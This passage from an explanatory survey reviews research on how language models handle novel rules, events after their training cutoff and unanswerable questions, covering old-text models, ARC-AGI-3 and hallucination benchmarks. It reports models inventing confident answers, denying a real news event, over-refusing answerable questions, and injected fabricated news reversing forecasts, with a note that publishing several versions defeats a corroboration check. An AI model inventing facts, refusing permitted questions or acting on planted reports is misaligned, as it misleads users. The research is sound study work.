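$$R_{\text{task}}\le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

where B is again the largest possible loss. The idea behind it is simple. If each of nine steps goes wrong at most 1% of the time, the chain goes wrong at most 9% of the time, even if nobody has ever put those nine steps together before. The steps themselves have to be familiar. When they differ from the training steps, the bound gains an extra term for each step, and it may then guarantee very little.

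Model size cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Arizona State researchers also retrained two models larger than Qwen3-4B, and on new combinations LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. The training data are a more likely cause. They used about three million training examples (24,000 batches of 128), and for these tests every example had the same two-step form, so nothing in the data separated an operation from the one that usually follows it.

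In the missing-operation test, by contrast, Qwen3-4B was trained on 5,000 examples, 4,000 of them single steps, and the operations had meaningful names such as "Reverse" and "Rotate". Varied training on the individual steps probably explains the difference in results, though no experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time. In the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues on learning long problems from short ones, success also depends on the mix of training problems.

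### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Both experiments are open to the objection that their models are much smaller than the ones people consult. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* addresses this by training models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. It reports the same pattern at every size and concludes that the distribution of the training data matters more than scale.

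But all these models were trained on the same narrow data. Testing larger models trained only on letter puzzles doesn't show how a large model trained on most of the internet would behave. Developers also reward commercial models for correct answers to many kinds of problems, and the theory in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* explicitly excludes that kind of training. GPT-4.1 solved no disguised planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* attributes the improvement to training for reasoning.

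The small experiments are still useful for finding causes. They show that a model can write a fluent, partly correct chain of reasoning and then revert to a pattern from its training. Researchers can also trace that pattern to a gap in the training data, which nobody can do with GPT-5. But these experiments can't be used to predict how often a large model will make the same kind of error, because its training data have different gaps.

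### Games without instructions

In all of these tests, the model either reads the rules or learns them from training examples. ARC-AGI-3 provides no rules or training examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, released it in March 2026 as a set of small games on coloured grids. The model sees the grid and a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. For example, one action might slide a shape and another might turn it, and the level might end when the shape matches a pattern in the corner.

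The Foundation designed the games to need no language or specialist knowledge, and people who tried them could solve them all. It scores a model partly on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything thousands of times gets little credit. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model won 30% of the games.

The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.50% for the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the Foundation published in September, gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

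The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the grid to the model and the model's actions back to the game. It also affects how much of the earlier play the model can still use, which matters in a long game because the full record may not fit into the model's input. The 62.7% came from the Foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the record of earlier play.

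The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, and the Foundation uses it that way. The 99.9% figure measures what the model can do with its maker's own software around it. With that software, it discovered the rules of practically all the games and played them efficiently. The difference between the two figures does not represent progress over time.

Since the model was the same, the 37-point gap must come from the software. Difficulty in keeping track of earlier observations apparently accounted for much of what looked like an inability to work out new rules. Qwen3-4B had a similar problem on a much smaller scale when it stopped writing down the current string and the remaining operations.

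The games may have been less new to the models by September. The Foundation tested models on unpublished games, so each game's rules should have been unfamiliar. But the format had been public for six months, and companies could have trained their models on the published games or on imitations. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 0.50% came from such training and how much from a more general ability to explore.

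### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unlike a game, whose designer knows how to win it, the test had no known answers when it began. AI solved two of the problems within a fixed budget. If a problem really was open, the model cannot have copied the proof from its training text.

Researchers need to check that a problem is new to the model. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published papers he hadn't known about. A problem listed as open may already have a published solution, and that solution may be in the training data.

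Two out of 68 is a low success rate, about 3%, but most mathematicians would solve none of these problems on demand, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. Even one genuine solution refutes the claim that a model can only return results already in its training text. It doesn't show that the methods were new, since a proof can combine known techniques in an untried order.

### From puzzles to open-ended events

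Low scores on altered or undisclosed rules have been a poor guide to what the next models would do. Despite the 0.50% score in March, it was clear by the summer that language models could learn an unfamiliar game. For questions about the future, this ability is most directly useful when somebody has written the new rules down. When a government passes a tax law unlike any before it, a model can read the text and work out what a particular company will owe. This task resembles addition in base eleven, and an accountant can check the result.

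Predicting how a war between nuclear powers would unfold differs from playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, where the model can try an action and see the effect at once. The game's rules stay fixed while the model learns them, and the designer has made sure that a solution exists. A government in a nuclear crisis cannot test a strike to see what happens, and its opponent may behave differently because it is being studied.

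Models can be trained by reward on puzzles and mathematics because the answers are known, but not on questions about a future war. If recent progress depends on this kind of training, models that score higher on games may be only slightly better at answering questions about open-ended events.

Solving puzzles and analysing a crisis require some of the same skills, such as keeping track of many facts, accepting premises that contradict common sense and following their consequences through several steps. Models have become better at tasks that require these skills, but puzzle scores don't show how much that improves judgements about real events.

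## How models treat events after their training ended

Like games and puzzles, historical events have known answers that researchers can use to test a model, provided its training text stops before those events. Researchers can train a new model only on text from before a world war, then ask it about the war as a future event. They can also give an existing model news from after its training cutoff to test how it handles a report it cannot confirm from its training.

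### Models trained only on old text

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't work reliably, though it would be much cheaper than training a new one. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that later knowledge still gets into the answers, especially when it is linked to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model playing a banker in 1930 might advise against lending to Germany without mentioning Hitler, and nobody could tell whether the advice was based on knowledge of the 1920s or on hindsight.

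An old-text model avoids this because its makers train it from scratch. Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest such model that its makers knew of in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe its training text as 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because it is the current cutoff for the public domain in the United States.

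*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents the smallest of the three models, with just under a billion parameters. Its training text consists of 12,262 books in Chinese, selected as written before 1840, the year from which Chinese historians conventionally date the modern period.

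### Checking where the training text ends

The obvious check is to ask a model about later events. Luo and colleagues asked each model 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail not given in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

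| Model | Training text ends | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Talkie's 0.9% in the last column is only about nine of its 1,025 later events. But these models also fail to recall most of the events before their cutoffs, so failing to recall a later event is weak evidence that the training text never mentions it. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events appear in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably has fewer mentions than one from within the period.

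Another check, which involves no questions, measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model. The usual unit is bits per byte, where a byte is about one English letter and each extra bit halves the probability of the text. Before post-training, Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on events after it. Over 100 letters the difference adds up to 47 bits, which makes the description of the later event about a hundred trillion times less probable. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on modern text, shows no such rise over the same decades, so descriptions of later events aren't simply harder to predict.

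Liu refined this comparison with Chinese annals compiled after 1840 that narrate events from before and after that year. Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise score by a modern model's score on the same passages, which removes most of the effect of passages that are hard for any model. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. It barely changed for four modern general-purpose models scored the same way.

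The rise began around 1820, though, twenty years before the 1840 cutoff. Officials didn't compile the court records of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856, so text collected up to 1840 contains little about the 1830s. To test this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models, one on the original text and one on the same text plus later court records and some other late books, which made it 2.7% longer. The added text cut the rise from 33% to 16%, and the two models differed only on events from the 1820s onward, where the added records begin. Modern models' training data also has thin coverage of the period just before the cutoff, but the lag is probably months instead of decades.

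### How later text gets in

Cataloguing errors are one source of leaks. Libraries often date a journal by the year it first appeared. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its twentieth-century volumes passed Luo and colleagues' filter for text before 1913, and an early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Liu had a worse problem, because the Chinese collections carry no publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644 except scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. When Liu gave a model trained on this corpus a list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, the model supplied the next one, which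 dates from 1851.

Liu then had a modern language model sort the books again by title and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs that contained late names. The new model no longer continued the list correctly. But a search of the cleaned text for signs the filters hadn't used found at least four books that may be later than 1840 and 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed this material. A model trained on old text can therefore pass every check on its output and still have later text in its training data.

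Transcription and post-training can also introduce modern facts and style into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues avoided using modern image-reading models to transcribe old pages because those models sometimes inserted modern facts. Older software does not, but it makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. To teach Talkie to hold a conversation, they used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies. After this stage, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list such as "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1913.

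### What old-text models make of later decades

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This early result is easy to overinterpret because the measure mixes unfamiliar words with unexpected events, so it can't stand in for a forecast. For example, a description of the first satellite contains the word "Sputnik", which a reader in 1930 would find improbable even if they fully expected space flight.

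A correct written answer about a later event may come from foresight or from later text that leaked into the training data. Asked who was president in 1936, a version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who had just won a second term as governor of New York by a wide margin. Nobody could have guessed the titles of the laws, so Levine and colleagues rightly treat the answer as a leak. From the name alone, it would have been impossible to tell foresight from leakage. Talkie also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so it can't provide a clean test of whether text from 1930 pointed towards another war.

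Liu gives a small example of an old-text model handling something new to it. The prompt was the start of a definition of "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese word for a train. The model with leaked text completed the definition with "what is now called a train". Lüshi-1840's completion was that the carriage got its name because it has the force of fire. That is a reasonable guess from the parts of the word, but this prompt is one of two that Liu picked from fourteen as illustrations.

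Programming gives a cleaner test, because no digital computer existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed old-text models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter of a message five places forward, and the model had to write the function that decodes the message. It solved this by copying the original function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but the model may also have succeeded by chance, since the test counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. The models improved slowly with more training computation, but stayed far behind models trained on the web.

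The models' lack of ability is a serious obstacle to using any of these results. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and GPT-1900 23.9%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, scored 51.6%.

Part of this gap comes from modern subjects and wording. To estimate how much, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the twin's lead. They suspect that transcription errors and the mix of subjects in old books explain the rest. Yakura and colleagues add that no available model differs from an old-text model only in its cutoff, so any such comparison also reflects differences in the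 quality and subjects of the training text.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found a further gap between what Talkie has learned and what it can write. Their 866 questions ask for answers that fit a given setting between 1831 and 1930, such as a history written by an Indian nationalist in 1922. Talkie did better than the other open models when the researchers scored the probabilities each model gave to ready-made answers. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial ones. So if Talkie writes a poor forecast for 1950, the cause may be its weak writing rather than a limit on what could be foreseen from the text of 1930.

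### Could such a model discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how experimenters might run such a test, by removing the theory from the training text, supplying the observations available beforehand and some consistency requirements, and checking whether the model arrives at principles like Einstein's. The paper argues that if models could rediscover old theories but never find new ones, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test.

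A project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted something similar with GPT-1900, a model of 3.3 billion parameters. Its standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", according to the description of a later version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The later version starts from a stricter base and receives extra training on physics texts from before 1900. Further stages train it to follow instructions and reward it for discoveries.

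Given GPT-1900's score on school science, a failure to derive relativity from the right observations would prove little. Even Talkie would probably fail, and so would most people who passed school science. A success would be more interesting, but the experimenters would have to rule out leakage and hints in the question. They know which observations mattered, and a prompt that listed only those would give the model part of what Einstein had to work out himself.

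Disguising the physics so that a modern model can be used instead of one trained on old text can reduce the model's accuracy to chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on five pairs of competing explanations, three of them from the history of science, asking which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the subject. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names included, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every quantity was renamed.

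Relativity was the exception, with 100% in every version. The expression

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2}}$$

gives it away whatever the letters are called. This is one fairly small model and 60 trials per version, but the results do suggest that its judgement depended on recognising famous cases. A disguise that leaves the equations intact can't make relativity new to such a model.

### News that a model cannot check

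Commercial models are much more capable than Talkie, and news outlets report events from after their cutoffs every day. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) used such events to study what happens when a forecasting system finds an invented news story. Their questions covered share prices, sport, politics and economic data in 2026. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible report of an event that never happened, and the researchers placed it among four genuine passages. They had first asked the five tested models about 20 events from 2026 without giving them documents, and every model answered "unknown" each time.

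In one part of the study, four of the models received each passage alone, with the date, and had to classify it as fabricated or not.

| Model | Invented passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

The models also rejected 46% of the genuine news on average, so they are worse detectors than the middle column alone suggests. When a model calls a passage fabricated, the odds that it is invented only about double. If one passage in five is invented, as in this experiment, a passage the model calls fabricated has about a 35% chance of being invented. That chance falls to about 2% if one passage in a hundred is invented.

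When making forecasts, the models no longer treated the invented story as suspect. The story reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that it contradicted, and 74% of those on sport, politics and economic data. Only 17% of the share-price forecasts reversed by chance when they were repeated without the story. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions on shares, compared with 64% for the invented one. The simplest system gave the invented event as the reason for its forecast in 95% of its written explanations, and questioned whether the event was real in only 6%. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the task, which requires a model to weigh evidence but not to check it.

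When the researchers gave the models two invented stories that pointed to opposite outcomes, the forecasts became more confident than they had been with neither story, and followed whichever one the model gave more weight.

It's not surprising that the models could not separate true news from false, since a model can compare a report only with its training text and the rest of its input. The training text may show that a report contradicts an established fact or has an odd style, but it can't show what happened after training ended. A true report of an unprecedented event also looks implausible compared with the training text, because nothing like the event has happened before. An invented report may look more plausible, since its author can make it resemble earlier news.

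The models had some ability to tell invented passages from real ones. When told that exactly one of five was invented, they picked it 94% of the time. A real forecaster never gets that hint, and the result doesn't show how the models recognized the invented passage.

The evidence for whether a reported event happened is mostly outside the passage, since other people usually report real events too. Zhang and Stadie tested this in their own versions of two leading forecasting systems, which run many searches and combine several forecasts. In one system, a supervising model reads the separate forecasts. In 29% of runs, it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it can overrule the average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Waiting for a second report would have caught many of the invented events, though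 it would also mean missing the first hours of a real crisis, when there may be only one report. An attacker could also get past this check by publishing several versions of the same story.

When the systems had to find the articles themselves, those that searched many times retrieved the invented story in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. Both large systems are reconstructions that search a fixed archive, so the rate on the open web may differ.

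### When memory and a document disagree

A model can reject a false report more easily if its training text covers the event. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared how models handle events before and after their training cutoffs, using 3,629 questions. For each question, Lai and Huang prepared one passage with the true answer, one with a false answer, and one with no answer. The six models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several releases old.

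The basic prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed when they conflicted. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer for 42.7% of the earlier events and 92.0% of the later ones. Without any passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about later events correctly, so they rarely had a correct answer to weigh against the false one in the passage.

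Asking models to check the passage before answering made all five tested do worse on the earlier events. The prompt, which Lai and Huang call Verify, asks whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then tells the model to base its answer mainly on the passage. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly under the basic prompt, despite a false passage naming Julian Castro, but gave Castro's name under Verify. Across all the earlier events, its rate of false answers rose from 33.9% under the basic prompt to 87.0% under Verify.

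Lai and Huang separated the two parts of this instruction on 902 later questions. Telling the models to prefer the passage, without asking for a check, produced more false answers than the basic prompt in all five models they compared. Adding the check reduced the number somewhat. The extra false answers therefore came mainly from the rule about which source to prefer, although other differences in the prompts' wording may have contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave fewer false answers under Verify, nearly always by declining to answer rather than by answering correctly. It also declined more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy there fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

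Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. This recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on the earlier events, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages. It looks like a good rule for a system that answers questions about settled facts.

This prompt is risky for unprecedented news because it tells the model that a passage is likely to be wrong if it conflicts with what the model learned. A true report that a long-serving president is no longer in power would conflict in this way. On the later events, o4-mini's accuracy with true passages was only 2.5 percentage points lower under this prompt than under the basic one. But most of those questions probably concerned matters on which the model had no earlier belief, so accuracy could have fallen much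 more on the few reports that overturn something well established.

### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The technology magazine Wired soon asked four chatbots about it. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened, while Claude and Gemini reported it. The capture came after the underlying models' training cutoffs, so the two correct answers must have depended on search results.

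The two denials were worse than ignorance. "I have no information about that" would have been a true statement, and the models in Zhang and Stadie's study gave that kind of answer when asked about recent events. ChatGPT and Perplexity treated the absence of an event from the information they used as evidence that it had not occurred. That inference is reasonable for the eighteenth century, which many books cover, but worthless for the same morning. (Tests of whether models admit ignorance more generally measure abstention, a separate problem.)

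The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University traced the fault to the decision about when to search. The model or other software has to make that decision before any results arrive, based partly on the wording of the question. A request for today's football scores obviously needs a search. But if a user asks why the United States invaded Venezuela, a model whose training text contains no such invasion may treat the question as a false premise and answer without searching. The decision is therefore most likely to be wrong for unexpected news.

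Google's Gemini 3 sometimes treated the present as a hypothetical future. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it just before its release in November 2025. He reported that it denied the year was 2025 and said he was tricking it, until he noticed that he had left its search tool off. Telling a model today's date may not be enough if the model treats the date as part of a story or a test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the Maduro case as evidence that they are fundamentally unreliable whenever something new happens, because they are stuck at the time of their training. The counterargument is that search largely fixes this. Claude and Gemini gave the right answer on the same day, and Lai and Huang's larger-scale results also support this view. When given a true passage, the six models correctly answered between 71.6% and 86.9% of questions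 about later events under the basic prompt, compared with at most 10.0% from memory.

Marcus is right about a model on its own, but a chatbot with search is a different system. Search gives a model reports but no way to judge them. The same six models under the same prompt also accepted between 71.6% and 94.1% of the false answers about later events. A chatbot that accepts whatever it retrieves would have been right about Maduro, but equally confident about an invented coup.

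Four answers to one question can't show how often this kind of failure occurs. A larger audit tested six chatbots over 14 days on 2,100 questions drawn from BBC news. That is enough to measure how often a chatbot gets recent news wrong. But two weeks of news consist mostly of familiar kinds of events, such as court cases, elections and football results, so even a very high score wouldn't show how a chatbot handles the rare report that nobody expected.

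## Invented answers to questions that cannot be answered

A chatbot that lacks a piece of information may supply an answer anyway instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known.

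Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the errors first arise from the statistics of learning from text and persist because of how developers score finished models.

### Facts without a pattern

A model learns to spell because the same patterns recur in nearly every sentence. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a date in its training text can't work it out. To turn this into a bound on errors, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a sorter of statements. Take an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the sorter is wrong in a share m of cases, the share of errors in the text that the model itself generates satisfies

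$$\text{err}\ge 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is as a predictor of text. For a birthday that never appeared in training, sorting is no better than a coin toss, so m is one half and 2m is 1. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the second term tiny. A well-calibrated model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one.

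To estimate how many facts are like this, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

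The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never invents an answer. Its δ is very large because real text doesn't look like its output, but a user wouldn't mind. The bound therefore applies to models before post-training.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory counted a statement as a fact if it belonged to the range of documents the training text came from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, so a correct forecast of an unprecedented event would count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' newer version instead divides statements into valid and erroneous ones.

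Learning from text also seems not to teach a model when to admit ignorance. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity on historical statements. A perplexity of 31 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones. It scored 31 on real events, 75 on invented ones and 133 on real people doing invented things, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the emperor with the art of flying. (Some of this gap may reflect odd wording, since flight is a rare topic in court histories.)

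The model used phrases of uncertainty less often in its answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in its answers to familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to court manners, because ministers wrote "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed reply. They call the reversal only suggestive, since it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. None of the eight small models they tested, in three languages, expressed uncertainty more often on unfamiliar questions.

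### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance and one gives partial credit.

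Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

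OpenAI's shorter account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much the choice of score matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini gave 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% right answers and 26% wrong ones, and abstained on the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini ahead. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer model −56. Even a penalty of one-twentieth of a point would reverse the ranking.

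OpenAI cut the error rate by two-thirds while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so leaderboards can't fully determine how a model behaves. This complicates Kalai and colleagues' argument that adding a few specialised tests won't help much until the leaderboards change. Comparing models before and after a stage of training gives better evidence that rewards matter.

### Unanswerable questions

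*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. More than 35,000 of the questions have no proper answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes answerable questions to detect models that refuse everything. Three sets on mathematics and science pair each original problem with a copy that omits the facts needed to solve it.

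Two of the benchmark's six categories directly concern novelty. "Answer Unknown" covers questions that have no documented, agreed answer and would still have none if the user supplied more detail. "Stale" covers questions whose answers in the training text may be out of date because of recent events.

The models did well on questions with unknown answers, scoring nearly perfectly on one set, but struggled with the other categories. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. On one set of stale questions, models that answered more of the answerable items correctly also tended to abstain less often on the items where they should have abstained.

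Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the models had become more accurate. The models often invented the missing facts and then solved the problem. Their reasoning text contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers.

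Saved versions of one open model, Tülu 3, help locate the cause. Abstention mostly improved while its developers trained it on example answers and human preferences, then got worse when they rewarded it for verifiably correct results. That fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since such training rewards lucky guesses but never justified refusals. A small model identified the abstentions and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

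### Names that refer to nothing

A user may also ask about something that doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names for such things, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names that never appear in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Some may still belong to real things, because the collection is incomplete and ends in 2023.

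The wording of the question often made a large difference. When asked whether an invented term exists, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain in 2.8% of cases. When asked what the term means, it failed in 35%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting, the figures were 4% and 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such gap for invented events and titles, failing about 29% of the time on both questions. The effect of wording matters to anyone exploring the future with a model, because a question like "Why did the 2031 grain treaty fail?" assumes there was a treaty, and the model may invent one.

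GPT-OSS-20B invented answers less often on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one, at least among the replies it finished. So longer reasoning doesn't always make the problem worse, even if some ways of training models to reason longer do.

A model can't distinguish a name that refers to nothing from one that people coined after its training ended. To a model whose training text stopped in 2019, "COVID-19" would have looked much like an invented disease. The model should reply that it doesn't recognise the term. Training it to reject unfamiliar names could encourage it to deny real events, as two chatbots did when Maduro was captured. Jung and Gonen noticed that models often abstain when a search finds nothing, but searches also find nothing in the first minutes of a real event.

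The models that abstained most often on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand, 17% still contained a false claim about something related.

### Questions about events after the cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have answered them reliably before the event. The prompt told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. The researchers then located the dates at which each model's answers suddenly got worse, and treated each date as a possible boundary of the model's training text.

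| Model | Declined, before the first drop | Declined, after the last drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 32% |
| Grok-4 | 7% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions in the last column. When the other models did answer, most of their answers were wrong. But a high rate in that column can come from a general reluctance to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions about events before February 2023 and 47% of those about events between then and December 2024, though its developer says its training covered both periods.

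A rule such as "decline if the event is after your cutoff" won't work if the model has the wrong cutoff date. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues measured it as September 2023.

Explicitly inviting a model to admit ignorance may help. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer questions about nearly every later event in this test, but it gave meanings for a third of the invented terms in Jung and Gonen's test, which contained no such invitation. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the difference.

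These benchmarks mostly tested models that are now at least a generation old. The more recent models in Zhang and Stadie's study, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, always answered that they didn't know about events in 2026. But each model was asked only 20 questions, so its true rate of invention could still be as high as about 14%, and none of the questions was about a made-up name.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

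In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the incentive to abstain into training. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns c, a value in between. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring on a different scale, because multiplying their points by 1 − t and adding t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

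Ordinary reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. A model that solves a fifth of its problems early in training earns 0.2 per attempt on average, but if c is 0.4, it earns twice that by always abstaining. Once it does so, it makes too few attempts to learn from. One small model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise a different quantity,

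$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so training keeps pushing the model to try.

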